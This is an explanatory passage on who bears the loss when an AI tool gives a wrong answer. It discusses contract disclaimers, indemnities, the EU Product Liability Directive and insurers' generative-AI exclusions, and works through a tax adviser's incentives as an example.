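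The law firm A&O Shearman describes a "squeezed middle" of application developers and deployers who are liable to their own customers but cannot pass the loss on to the model's developer, whose terms exclude liability for it. Such a company may know which design change would prevent the error but be unable to make it.

A disclaimer in the adviser's contract with the developer does not bind the client, who never agreed to it. The adviser can limit her liability in her own engagement letter, but the client cannot tell from a limit alone whether anyone checked the opinion. The Product Liability Directive prevents manufacturers from using contracts to exclude liability to injured people, so in Europe contract terms matter most for the financial and professional losses that the Directive does not cover.

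Indemnities can shift losses to the developer. Microsoft's promise to protect customers from copyright claims does not help someone who relied on a wrong answer. A developer confident in its tool could also promise to cover wrong answers, provided that the user had opened the linked sources. This would be conditional liability set by contract, and the software could record whether the user had done so.

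Insurance determines whether there is any money to pay damages. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that liability creates much of the demand for insurance, and that insurers can reward safer developers by tying premiums to standards and certification. Insurers could also reward careful users by charging less to firms that test their AI tools and keep the results.

Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional terms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies do not usually cover professional mistakes, but the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad AI exclusion for policies that do. If the tax adviser's policy had such an exclusion, a court could hold her liable for all $200,000, but the company might recover only what she could pay from her own assets.

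The exclusion would also affect how carefully she worked. An adviser with only $20,000 to lose would skip the $300 check of the irrelevant records because it would reduce her own expected loss by $240, even though it would reduce her client's by $2,400. *Insuring emerging risks* suggests compulsory insurance for developers or deployers, like the cover drivers must buy, which would at least guarantee the injured party a minimum payment. To change her behaviour as well, the insurer would have to ask whether she makes the check and charge her more if she does not.
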